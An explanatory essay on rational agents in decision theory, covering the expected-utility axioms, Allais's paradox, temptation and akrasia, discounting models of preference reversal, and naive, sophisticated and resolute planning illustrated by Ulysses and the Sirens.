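# Ideal rational agents in decision theory: temptation, stable plans and inner conflict

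## What decision theory assumes about an ideal agent

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices depend on her desires and beliefs. Philosophers mostly study its normative branch, which sets out the conditions these attitudes must meet for the agent to count as rational. Steele and Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), call this a minimal account of rationality because it requires only that the agent's desires and beliefs cohere, not that her desires be worth having or her beliefs reasonable. Economists use much of the same theory to explain and predict what consumers, firms and voters do.

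The agent in these theories is ideal in that it has coherent preferences and never fails to act on them. Few theorists suppose that people are quite like this. The description is an idealisation, an assumption that theorists know is false of real agents but make in order to simplify a model or state a standard. Philosophers and economists usually picture the ideal agent as one that does not give in to temptation, carries out its plans, and acts on a single coherent ranking of its options, but only part of this picture comes from the formal theory.

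### Preference, utility and a gamble

To prefer one option to another is to rank it higher. Most philosophers take this ranking to be a judgement about which option is more desirable, and they use it to explain what the agent chooses. Many economists instead use "revealed preference", the view that an agent prefers whatever she chooses or is disposed to choose. The difference matters because, on the economists' view, nobody can choose against her own preferences.

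If an agent can rank her options without gaps or cycles, then each option can be given a number, called its utility, that is higher for options she prefers. These numbers show the order of her preferences but not their strength, which decision theorists measure using lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If that happens when the lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4 without any change in her attitudes. For the same reason, the numbers can't be used to compare one person's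 satisfaction with another's.

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, imagines deciding whether to live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year. There is a 50% chance that the boat is seaworthy. A year on a sound boat has a utility of 200, a year on one that suffers storm damage has a utility of 20, and staying at home has a utility of 100 whatever the state of the boat. Sailing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, against 100 for staying, so she should sail. If the chance of a sound boat fell below 4/9, or about 44%, she should stay at home. In general, for an act A and possible states of the world S₁, S₂ and so on,

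EU(A) = Σ p(Sⱼ) · u(outcome of A in Sⱼ),

and the theory tells the agent to choose an act for which this sum is highest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), this is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of choosing well as a means to what one wants, whatever that is.

### The four axioms

The claim that a rational agent has to weigh outcomes by this formula needs an argument. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known one in 1944. They started from preferences alone and laid down four conditions, or axioms, on preferences over lotteries.

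Completeness requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But a sensible person probably need not rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers therefore think that rationality permits incomplete preferences, provided that the agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules.

Transitivity requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence is the money pump. Suppose that she would swap A for B and B for C, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, she makes both swaps and then pays a little to get A back. She now has what she began with, less the payment, and each step was acceptable to her. (Some writers on artificial intelligence have since applied the argument to advanced AI systems.)

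Continuity requires that when B lies between A and C in an agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. So however terrible an outcome is, a small enough chance of it can be worth taking. Many people reject this when asked to risk death for $10, though they would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a small risk of death.

Independence has caused the most trouble. It requires that a preference between two lotteries depend only on where they differ, so that any part they share drops out. The economist Maurice Allais published a counterexample in 1953, in which one of a hundred tickets decides the prize:

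| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky option | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safe option | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky option | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. Within each choice, both options give the same prize for tickets 1–89, and if those tickets are ignored, the two choices are identical. Independence therefore rules out the common pattern. Defenders of the axiom argue that a reason for choosing one act over another must come from cases where the acts lead to different results. The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that instrumental rationality requires this, and Thoma discusses the view that an agent may reasonably care about certainty itself, which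 is a feature of the whole lottery rather than of any single ticket.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function by which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The result does not imply that she calculates anything. Some theorists take utility to be a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire. Others take it to be only a convenient summary of preferences, so for them, telling an agent to maximise expected utility just means telling her to have preferences that obey the axioms.

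### What the axioms leave open about time

All of this concerns an agent at one moment, and a simple case shows how much that leaves out. A woman is paid on the 28th of each month. At the start of the month, she plans to save £200 of her pay and prefers this to spending it. On payday, she prefers to spend it. She has learned nothing new about her finances or the things she might buy, and a week later she wishes she had saved the money.

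Suppose an agent assigns saving a utility of 1 and spending a utility of 0 on the 1st, then swaps the numbers on the 28th. If she ranks lotteries by expected utility on both days, her preferences satisfy all four axioms on each day. Transitivity applies within a single ranking, and she has a different ranking on each day, so her reversal doesn't count as a cycle. Criticizing the reversal requires a principle that compares the two days, and none of the axioms does that.

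Her change of mind is a preference reversal, which occurs when an agent's preference between two options switches over time without new information about them. It is also a case of temptation, because the reversal is temporary, happens at the time of action, and conflicts with what she prefers both before and afterward.

Economists who want to exclude such cases add a separate assumption of stability, often by discounting future benefits at a constant rate. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes a methodological rule that economists should assume a change in preferences only as a last resort. Stigler and Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, made this rule a research programme, explaining differences in conduct by prices and incomes and assuming that tastes vary little over time or between people. Economists have good reason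 to be sparing with changes of preference in their models, because a theorist who may postulate a new taste whenever the data don't fit can explain anything, but this gives the saver no reason to think that she has made a mistake.

### Which assumption carries which idealisation

The claim that temptation does not change the ideal agent's preferences depends on this added assumption of stability. Thoma calls this stability time consistency, meaning that the agent never reverses her preference between two actions merely because the time to choose is closer.

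Decision theory also assumes dynamic consistency, which means that the agent chooses at each later point what its earlier plan prescribed. Stable preferences do not guarantee this. Suppose that someone with the common preferences in Allais's case first learns whether the winning ticket is among 1–89, and chooses only if it is not. Both choices are then between $1 million for certain and ten chances in eleven of $5 million. If she considers only what can still happen, as the principle of separability requires, she will choose the same way in both. She will then depart from at least one of the plans she would have made at the outset, although her preferences over the prizes have not changed. Some defenders of Allais's preferences avoid this inconsistency by rejecting separability and telling her to keep to the plan.

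An agent can also have unstable preferences and still carry out her plan. The saver might be tempted by the shops on payday and prefer to spend the £200, but transfer it anyway because she had decided to. Whether an agent can prefer one thing and deliberately do another is part of the dispute. The wording of the condition also matters. In Thoma's version, an agent is dynamically consistent if she makes no plans that she can foresee she will not execute. A saver who foresees that she will spend the money could meet this condition by never planning to save.

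Decision theory also assumes that one coherent ranking governs what the agent does. Most of this assumption comes from completeness and transitivity, which together guarantee a single ranking at the time of choice, with no gaps or cycles. The rest is a further rule that the agent chooses the option she ranks highest. People seem to break this rule when they act intentionally against their own present judgement of what is best, which philosophers call akrasia. If preference just is choice, the rule is true by definition and akrasia cannot occur, but if preference is a judgement, the rule is a substantive assumption about the agent. A woman who still judges on payday that saving would be best, and spends anyway, has failed in a different way from the saver whose judgement has changed, even though both spend the money.

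### Three uses of the ideal

People often object that nobody is like the ideal agent. How much this objection matters depends on what the ideal is for.

A social scientist may offer the ideal agent as a simplified description of people. Every model contains some false assumptions, so an objection has to do more than point to one. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, argue that a critic has to show that the model's result depends on the falsehood. William Niskanen, for example, explained the growth of the public sector with a model in which officials maximise their budgets, and if they do not, his conclusion no longer follows. Other results hardly depend on rationality. Gary Becker derived the main results of demand theory for consumers who choose at random, because a limited budget was enough to produce them. Modellers also often say that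 individual errors cancel out in the aggregate. A model of total saving could ignore such errors if people missed their savings targets by as much in one direction as in the other, but not if most of them err towards spending.

A more modest defence of false descriptions, which Mongin connects with the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", is that we can start with the model of a fully rational agent and learn from where it fails. Mongin finds that this method yields less than its users hope. It also does not help philosophers who use decision theory to infer a person's beliefs and desires from her behaviour. They need people to obey the axioms most of the time, so a common violation such as Allais's is a serious problem for them.

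An economist may also claim only that people behave *as if* they were ideal agents. Milton Friedman's example was the expert billiard player, who does no physics at the table but whose shots come out much as though he had calculated the paths of the balls. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski separate two kinds of realism that the example can blur. An assumption is psychologically realistic if it describes what goes on in people's heads, and behaviourally realistic if it describes what they do. An "as if" model needs only behavioural realism, so it can be faulted for getting people's actions wrong but not their thoughts. If the model treats the saver as an ideal agent with a fixed preference for saving, it forecasts £2,400 in her account after a year. If the account is empty, the forecast is wrong, whatever she was thinking. Friedman's player also has to make good shots to count as an expert, whereas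 a person can have a salary without being good at saving it.

Finally, the ideal may be a standard of rationality. Evidence that people fall short of a standard does not count against it, any more than arithmetical mistakes count against arithmetic. Thoma makes this point about Allais's preferences, arguing that someone who uses expected utility theory to judge choices need not be troubled by how common those preferences are. A critic has to argue that rationality does not require what the standard requires, and a pattern of choice that seems reasonable on reflection is better evidence for this than one that is merely common. The objection that people cannot calculate expected utilities applies to the theory as advice. Someone who estimates them badly may do better with a rule of thumb, but the theory can still be right about which decisions were rational.

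The saver's preferences satisfy the four axioms on both the 1st and the 28th. Mongin, following the social theorist Jon Elster, would call this a "thin" standard because it tests only whether preferences are consistent, while a "broad" standard also tests whether the beliefs and desires are themselves rational. By a broad standard, her taste for spending might itself be irrational, but a thin standard gives grounds for criticism only if it compares her preferences at different times. Anyone who calls her irrational for being inconsistent therefore has to defend stability, or keeping to plans, as a separate requirement.

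## Temptation as a foreseeable change of preference

When the saver spends her £200 on payday, her friends might say that she gave in to temptation, acted against her better judgement, was weak-willed, couldn't help it, or simply changed her mind. Philosophers distinguish between these descriptions, and which of them fits her depends on details not yet given.

### Temptation and its relatives

If temptation is just a temporary reversal of preference at the time of action, the saver gave in to it whether or not she made a mistake. Some philosophers define temptation as involving a mistake. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, takes it to be an incitement to go against an earlier decision without good reason, so by his definition giving in is never reasonable. The neutral definition suits the saver's case better, because whether she was irrational is the point in dispute.

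The saver is akratic only if she still thinks, as she pays, that she ought to be saving the money. Donald Davidson's definition of akrasia, which Schwenkler quotes, also requires her to believe that she could save it. The akratic saver's judgement about what is best has not changed, so she has had a preference reversal if a preference is whatever her choices show, but not if it is a judgement about what is best.

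The philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes weakness of will from akrasia, though the two are often treated as the same thing. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, he describes a man who is convinced he should give up meat but goes on eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in, he is weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits he has never intended to stop, he is akratic but not weak-willed, because he has no resolution to abandon. For Holton, a resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to defeat desires she expects to have later, and weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to those desires. So if the saver merely planned to save, as one might plan to eat at a certain restaurant, dropping the plan makes her fickle at worst. If she resolved to save because she expected to be tempted on paydays, dropping the resolution makes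 her weak-willed, even if she now judges that spending is best.

Holton meant this to capture what people ordinarily call weakness of will, and that claim has not held up well. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, May and Holton (2012) ran experiments on how people use the phrase and concluded that the ordinary notion is a looser cluster affected by several factors. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) draws on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is the central failure and that Holton's cases are unsuccessful attempts to deal with it. Even so, "weakness of will" can still be a useful label for the failure Holton describes.

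Compulsion would excuse the saver, since a compelled person could not have done otherwise. Davidson took akratic action to be free. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, philosophers have long argued about whether and how to distinguish it from compulsion, often starting from a 1977 paper by Gary Watson. If the saver would have walked past the shop with her sister, it is hard to believe that she was compelled.

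She may also have changed her mind for a good reason. Schwenkler's example is a writer who gives up a morning's work to deal with a family emergency. If the saver's boiler broke on the 27th and she spent the £200 repairing it, she had learned something new that was relevant to her options, so her change of preference was not a reversal in the defined sense.

Holton also describes someone who foolishly resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like. After one day he is far thirstier than he had imagined, and he drinks. He has given up the resolution because of the very desire he meant it to withstand, but Holton does not call him weak-willed, because the revision was reasonable. Continuing to refuse water would have been mere stubbornness. He is also not akratic if he thinks drinking is best. His change of preference probably isn't temptation either, because he has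 learned how bad the thirst is and is unlikely to regret drinking. If he had foreseen the thirst exactly and regretted drinking the next day, he would have given in to temptation by the neutral definition, but he might still have been right to drink.

The same man could be akratic in keeping his resolution if he refused the water while judging that he ought to drink it. Yao (2017) argues in *Strong-willed Akrasia* that philosophers have neglected the possibility of being strong-willed in acting against one's best judgement. Holton would not count the thirsty man as an example, because he thinks strength of will, too, requires that it be reasonable to persist.

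### When today's plan is still the best plan tomorrow

The saver has been paid before, so on the 1st she can probably predict what she will want on the 28th. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz asked under what conditions someone who gets no new information will keep preferring his original plan.

He imagined a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period and gives each future satisfaction a weight. The weight can depend on the calendar date or on how far away the date is. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and this reason is as strong in March as in August. But if he gives the champagne little weight because September is a long way off, the weight will grow as September approaches. The weights that depend on distance cause the trouble.

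At the outset the agent chooses the plan with the highest weighted total. A month later, every remaining date is a month closer and so has a new weight. If he then works out the best way to consume what is left, he will usually arrive at a different plan and stop following the original one.

Strotz illustrates the exception with someone deciding in 1956 how to divide his consumption between 1957 and 1958. At that point the two years are one and two years away. In 1957 they are zero years and one year away. He will divide his consumption in the same way on both occasions if the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 has not changed. Write w(D) for the weight of a satisfaction D years away, with w(0) = 1. Then he needs

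w(2)/w(1) = w(1)/w(0).

For this to hold for any pair of years, however distant, each extra year of delay must multiply the weight by the same factor δ, so w(D) = δᴰ. Strotz proved that in his model this is the only kind of discounting under which a person who keeps reconsidering his plan will always confirm it. He called this the "harmony case".

He saw no reason to expect people's weights to take this form unless someone had taught them to plan that way. He guessed that most of us are born overvaluing satisfactions that are close in time. This would explain why people resolve to start saving next month, and why American car dealers offered loans with no payments due for the first two months. The US Army also gave volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which appealed to men who wanted the security of the army but didn't want to start serving right away.

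Strotz did not think such people irrational for having these preferences. He thought a rational person must take the coming conflict into account when he plans, for instance by binding himself in advance, but need not stick to an old plan that he no longer thinks best.

### Three formulas for discounting

Let A be the size of a reward, D the delay before it arrives and V its value to the agent now. Exponential discounting is Strotz's harmony case:

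V = A · δᴰ, with δ between 0 and 1.

In an example from Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, someone who discounts rewards by the same proportion for each extra day of delay and prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow must also prefer $10 in 100 days to $11 in 101 days. But most people who wouldn't wait a day for the extra dollar now would wait the extra day if both payments were months away.

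Hyperbolic discounting allows for this:

V = A / (1 + kD),

where a higher k means greater impatience. The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, credits this form of the equation to James Mazur and uses it to explain impulsive choice in general. Its origins lie in experiments in which pigeons divided their pecks between two sources of food in inverse proportion to the average delay at each. If k is 1 per day, a reward loses half its value when its delay goes from zero to one day, but only about 8% when the delay goes from ten days to eleven.

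Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, also called beta-delta discounting, adds a single penalty for anything that is not immediate:

V = A if the reward is immediate, and V = β · A · δᴰ if it is delayed, with β between 0 and 1.

The economist David Laibson borrowed this formula from an article about wealth transfers between generations. Ainslie reports that Laibson chose it because it has the main feature of a hyperbolic curve but is nearly as easy to work with as an exponential one.

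Suppose someone can have either 30 units of a reward on day 10 or 100 units on day 13. The table shows how much she values each option on day 0, when both are far off, and on day 10, when she can take the smaller one immediately.

| Discounting | Day 0: the 30 | Day 0: the 100 | Day 10: the 30 | Day 10: the 100 | Does she reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 2.73 | 7.14 | 30 | 25 | Yes |
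| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.5, δ = 0.8 | 1.61 | 2.75 | 30 | 25.6 | Yes |
| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | 3.22 | 5.50 | 30 | 51.2 | No, always the 100 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 30 | 21.6 | No, always the 30 |

With hyperbolic discounting, the smaller reward is worth 30/11 on day 0 and the larger one 100/14, so she prefers to wait. On day 10 the values are 30/1 and 100/4, and she prefers the smaller reward. She still prefers to wait on day 9, by 20 to 15, and her preference switches only about seven hours before the smaller reward arrives. With the quasi-hyperbolic formula, it switches when the smaller reward becomes immediate, because only then does the penalty stop applying to that reward.

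An exponential discounter never switches. As the rewards get closer, their discounted values grow by the same factor. The larger reward comes three days after the smaller one, so on any day up to the tenth her preference depends only on whether 100 × δ³ is more than 30. She prefers the larger reward if δ is 0.8, which makes 100 × δ³ equal to 51.2, and the smaller one if δ is 0.6, which makes it 21.6.

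The agent with a δ of 0.6 shows that an agent can be consistent without being patient. She gives up 100 units for 30 every time, but she planned to, and she is never tempted in the defined sense. Strotz likewise allows in a footnote that an inconsistent "spendthrift" may behave more conservatively than a consistent planner who discounts the future steeply. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy tried to explain addiction as the rational choice of people who care little about the future. Ainslie objects that many addicts try hard to stop and then relapse, often knowing exactly what the consequences will be. Steep but constant discounting might describe an addict who has never wanted to quit, but it can't describe one who threw away her cigarettes on Sunday and bought more on Monday.

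A person whose preferences reverse can lose much more than a single reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants a decent retirement but who, whenever a chance to save is near, prefers one more small indulgence first. Each indulgence costs her little, but she may reach retirement with nothing saved, even though she always planned to start soon.

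### Does discounting capture temptation?

None of the three formulas covers the regret that is part of temptation, because they assign value only to future rewards. A modeller who wants the saver to be sorry a week later has to add an assumption about how she ranks past rewards, which is easy to do. The formulas also leave out her judgement and her craving at the moment of choice, and this omission is harder to deal with.

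In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton describes several ways in which a desire can lead someone to abandon a resolution. The desire may overwhelm her judgement, so that she acts against what she thinks best. It may corrupt her judgement, so that she sincerely thinks spending is best, though she would not have thought so when calmer. Or it may move her so quickly that she never asks what would be best. A discount curve represents all of these as one value overtaking another, though they are different failures and may call for different remedies. Holton also points out that resisting temptation usually takes effort, and argues that any account on which people simply act on their strongest desire leaves this effort out.

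Ainslie admits that sudden cravings are a problem for the hyperbolic formula. A recovering addict may feel an intense craving while watching a television programme about drugs. The programme has not brought the drug any closer or made it easier to get, so the formula gives it the same value as before. Strotz's result doesn't cover this case either, because he assumed that only the discount weights shift as time passes, whereas a craving changes how much the drug itself appeals to the addict.

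One response is to treat craving as a separate influence on value. The economist George Loewenstein argued that hunger, pain, sexual desire and drug craving can each raise the value of what would satisfy them by more than new information would justify. In the quasi-hyperbolic formula, a reminder of the drug could then lift the penalty β just as immediacy does. Ainslie doubts that this explains why the preference is temporary. If reminders regularly made the drug more rewarding, the addict should come to expect this, value the drug more highly in advance, and so prefer it all along.

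Ainslie's own answer is that people predict their own behaviour and react to the prediction. The addict sees the programme and senses that she is now a little more likely to relapse. That expectation arouses some appetite, which makes relapse more likely still, and the cycle continues until the craving is intense. This can happen only if she could get the drug and isn't sure that she will refuse it, which fits some of the reports Ainslie cites. Alcoholics and opiate addicts in programmes that let them drink or use only on certain days said that they felt no craving on the others. Orthodox Jewish smokers, who never smoke on the Sabbath, reported no craving then but did crave cigarettes at work, where they also knew that they must not smoke. To explain the cravings at work, Ainslie suggests that an appetite is rather like a pet that begs at the table and stops only where begging never succeeds.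 The hypothesis is plausible, but the discount curve is only one part of it, so nobody could predict the addict's craving from her k alone.

Defenders of discounting can reply that it was meant only to model a pattern of choice. Bermúdez describes a division of labour in which philosophers ask how a person's judgement prevails or fails, psychologists look for the mechanisms of self-control, and decision theorists ask what a rational agent should choose when facing a series of decisions. A decision theorist needs to know that the saver prefers saving on the 1st and spending on the 28th, but not what goes on in her head in between. This is the "as if" defence again, and its success depends on whether the model gets people's actions right.

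It may well do so for the saver if the shops tempt her every payday and at no other time. But suppose she transfers the £200, then sees an advertisement on the 12th of the next month and withdraws the money. She could have withdrawn it on any day since payday, so a model based on delay doesn't explain why she did so on the 12th. The objection is then about her behaviour, which the model gets wrong, and no longer about her psychology.

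Schwenkler describes a kind of temptation that may involve no reversal of preference. A writer decides to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He answers a few emails, fetches coffee, reads a chapter of a book for inspiration and reformats his bibliography. By about twenty to twelve he has added a paragraph and a footnote. He does these other things because he doesn't want to write, but he never withdraws his decision, and each of them seems compatible with it. Schwenkler argues that this is possible because a decision often leaves open what counts as carrying it out. If the saver had decided only to "be careful with money this month", she could spend the £200 on small treats, each too cheap to count, without ever preferring to spend it.

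Discounting therefore models temptations well when they come from a reward being close, but poorly when they come from reminders or vague decisions. The source of a temptation also affects how well the agent can foresee it. She can name the day her preference will change if the trigger is payday, but if it is an advertisement, she may know only that one will probably tempt her before the end of the month. That is still enough warning for her to do something about it.

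## Three ways of choosing when preferences will change

If the saver knows on the 1st that on the 28th she will want to spend her pay, she can ignore the problem, tell her bank to move £200 as soon as the money arrives, or decide to make the transfer herself whatever she feels like doing on the day. Decision theorists call these naive, sophisticated and resolute choice. They often compare them using the story of Ulysses (Odysseus), who has to sail past the Sirens. Their singing lures sailors to their deaths.

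### One voyage, three results

Suppose that Ulysses has these choices:

- Before he comes within earshot, he can
  - block his ears with wax (worth 5 to him)
  - have his crew tie him to the mast, and listen (worth 8)
  - listen unbound
- If he listens unbound, he can then
  - sail on (worth 10)
  - steer for the rocks (worth 0)

The numbers give his preferences before he hears the song. He most wants to hear it and sail home free. But the sorceress Circe has told him what the song does, so he knows that if he hears it unbound, he will prefer to sail to the rocks.

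A naive agent picks the plan he currently likes best and ignores that his preferences will change. Naive Ulysses stays unbound because he plans to sail on, but when he hears the song, he follows his new preferences and steers for the rocks. He gets 0 by his original preferences.

A sophisticated agent predicts what he will choose later and plans around it. Ulysses rules out "listen unbound and sail on" because he predicts that he won't sail on. Listening unbound is then worth 0, against 5 for the wax and 8 for the ropes, so he has his crew tie him up. This is precommitment, the removal or penalising of a future option so that one's later self will not take it.

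A resolute agent makes the best plan and keeps to it even if he later prefers something else. A resolute Ulysses hears the Sirens' song without being tied to the mast and wants to steer for the rocks, but he sails on and gets 10.

The economist Peter Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, also uses the word "naive" for the sailors who died on the Sirens' island. They had never heard of the Sirens, so they thought they were choosing between a short route and a detour. A naive Ulysses makes a different mistake, because he has the warning and doesn't use it. Circe also told Ulysses about the wax and the ropes, without which a sophisticated agent would have had to take the detour.

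Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* works through an example that Hammond published in 1976. Someone would most like to take a drug for a while and stop before it harms him. Failing that, he would rather never start than become an addict, but once he has started he will prefer to carry on. The naive agent becomes an addict, the sophisticated agent never takes the drug, and the resolute agent takes it and stops in time. Many addicts probably also planned to stop in time.

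### The case for planning around oneself

The argument for sophistication begins with what Hammond calls consequentialism, the view that an agent's behaviour at any point in a decision tree should depend only on the consequences she can still reach. This leads to separability, the requirement that she continue in a certain way only if she would choose to do so had she arrived at that point with no history. So when Ulysses hears the song, the plan he made that morning gives him no reason to sail on.

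Many people think that plans and promises do give us reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that someone who cares about honouring commitments should count doing so as part of the outcome. Ulysses might feel ashamed of abandoning his plan. If the shame would be bad enough, he will prefer to sail on and there is no conflict. Otherwise, he still prefers the rocks even after taking the shame into account. This reply covers agents who value keeping their word, but defenders of resoluteness think that a plan can also bind someone who doesn't.

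The next premise is that an agent should not count a plan among her options if she can foresee that she will abandon it. This leads to backward induction, in which she starts from the last choice she might face, works out what she would do there, rules out the alternatives, and repeats this for each earlier choice until she reaches the present. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, asks why she would abandon the plan. She seems to do so because she obeys separability, and an agent who ignored it could carry the plan out. So backward induction can't support separability, because it already assumes it. Ulysses has other grounds for predicting that he would abandon his plan, though. According to Hammond, no sailor who heard the Sirens had ever had the willpower to leave, which is a good reason to ask to be tied up, whatever rationality requires.

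The argument also appeals to dynamic consistency. Sophisticated agents do what they planned because they make only plans that they expect to keep. Hammond gets the same result more simply, by treating each choice as the start of a new tree and looking only at what the agent does there. She then has no earlier plan to depart from, so she is consistent "by construction". But Lotito points out that on a definition like this, an agent is consistent however she moves through the tree. Even the Ulysses who ends up on the rocks would count as consistent, so this kind of consistency gives him no reason to prefer being tied to the mast.

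### The case for keeping to the plan

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that several plausible conditions on choice over time can conflict, and that the usual foundations of rational choice fail if we weaken the conditions to avoid the conflict. Verbeek lists these conditions as dynamic consistency, separability, and a requirement that an agent aim for the same outcome whether she needs one choice or several to reach it.

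Ulysses cannot meet all of these conditions. If he could settle the whole voyage with a single choice in harbour, he would choose to hear the song unbound and sail home. The naive agent makes that plan and then drops it, which violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent rejects the plan only because it takes two choices instead of one. The resolute agent keeps to the plan by ignoring separability. McClennen argues for giving up separability because the resolute agent does better by his own standards, getting 10 when the sophisticated agent gets 8 and the naive agent gets 0.

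This argument judges a way of choosing by its results. The philosopher David Velleman objects that whether a way of choosing is rational is a question of truth, so we can't settle it by asking which answer would benefit us. In Verbeek's example, someone in Stalin's Russia might have had a better life by believing everything the Communist Party claimed, but that would be no evidence that the claims were true. Verbeek concludes that success is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a way of choosing rational, although we need to be justified in expecting it to succeed. The objection is awkward for many orthodox decision theorists, because the money pump argument also judges preferences by their results.

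It is also doubtful that the resolute agent does better "by his own lights". The 10 comes from the preferences Ulysses had before the song, and while listening he would rank the rocks highest. According to Verbeek, McClennen claimed that resoluteness was superior only when the earlier and later selves can agree about what is best. By that test, Ulysses is a poor example of what McClennen was defending.

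Verbeek also describes an agent for whom no outcome is best. She tries to keep her greatest possible regret as small as she can, where regret is the gap between what she gets and the most she could have got from the options available. She chooses among three lotteries whose prizes depend on which of three events occurs:

| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret with A, B and C available | Greatest regret with only A and C |
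|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | $8 | $8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | $9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | $10 | $6 |

An agent has to take lottery B now or give it up and choose between lotteries A and C later. At the start she likes A best, but once B is gone she prefers C. The naive agent ends up with C, the sophisticated agent takes B, and the resolute agent gets A. It is hard to say that the resolute agent has done best, because when offered two lotteries at a time, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

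### Can an agent carry out a plan it no longer wants?

The argument for resoluteness also assumes that Ulysses can sail on. If preference just is choice, he can't both prefer the rocks and sail past them, so resolute choice is impossible by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that choosing against one's preferences to fulfil a plan seems to defy the notion of preference.

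If a preference is a judgement, Ulysses can prefer the rocks and still sail on, but he would then be akratic, because he would be acting against his own judgement. A defender of resoluteness has to say that rationality sometimes requires this, which is hard to believe if the song has convinced him. But the song may only have given him a craving, and he may still judge it best to go home. In that case his preference has not reversed, and even an agent who obeys separability ought to sail on. He needs self-control to do so, but he doesn't need a theory on which he should defer to his earlier plan.

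The encyclopedia suggests that defenders of resoluteness may not think Ulysses has a free choice at the later point. Perhaps a firm enough resolution leaves him unable to turn the ship. He would then get 10 instead of 8 because his resolution is more comfortable than the ropes, but either would stop him from turning. This is precommitment by psychological means, and a sophisticated agent would gladly use it.

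We should also separate what Ulysses ought to do when he hears the song from what he will do. Suppose he thinks he would sail on with probability q. Listening unbound then has an expected utility of 10q, so he should ask for the ropes unless q is above 80%. He can believe that he ought to keep to his plan and still doubt that he will. Given what happened to the other sailors, he should probably put q close to zero. A saver who has failed on the last six paydays has similar reason for doubt.

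### The same problem without a change of taste

Most defenders of resolute choice reject the independence axiom. In the two-stage version of Allais's case, people who reject it can face Ulysses's problem even though their tastes never change. Lotito traces this point to Howard Raiffa in 1968.

Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows an agent to give more weight to worse outcomes than an expected utility maximiser would. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses an agent called Rhoda, who values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each successive increase in utility, multiplied by the square of her chance of doing at least that well. A coin toss that yields a utility of either 100 or 0 is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, although its expected utility is 50.

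Suppose that $1 million has a utility of 100 for Rhoda, $5 million a utility of 200, and nothing a utility of 0. In the first of Allais's choices, the safe option is worth 100. The risky option gives her a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth

0.99² × 100 + 0.10² × 100 = 99.01,

and she prefers the safe option. But if she learns that the winning ticket is among 90–100, the risky option gives her ten chances in eleven of $5 million. This is worth (10/11)² × 200, or about 165, and she prefers it to the safe 100. If the ticket is among 1–89, both options pay $1 million.

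The philosopher Rachael Briggs uses a case of this kind against Buchak. Before Rhoda chooses, someone offers to tell her which group the winning ticket is in, and to give her a small bonus for listening. Say that the bonus adds 0.5 to the utility of every outcome. Her position is then like that of Ulysses:

| | Ulysses | Rhoda |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Listens unbound, steers for the rocks: 0 | Accepts the news, then takes the risky option: 99.51 |
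| Sophisticated | Has his crew tie him up: 8 | Refuses the news, takes the safe option: 100 |
| Resolute | Listens unbound, sails on: 10 | Accepts the news, still takes the safe option: 100.5 |

Rhoda ranks lotteries by the same rule throughout, but the news changes which lotteries she faces. An expected utility maximiser would not have this trouble, because the maximiser's preferences satisfy independence.

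Sophisticated Rhoda turns down free information and a bonus for taking it. Briggs argues that this is irrational, because accepting the news and then playing safe would have left her better off whichever ticket won. Buchak replies that this course of action was never available to her, since she could not have chosen all of it at any one time. Briggs answers that it was available, because she could have taken each step when she came to it.

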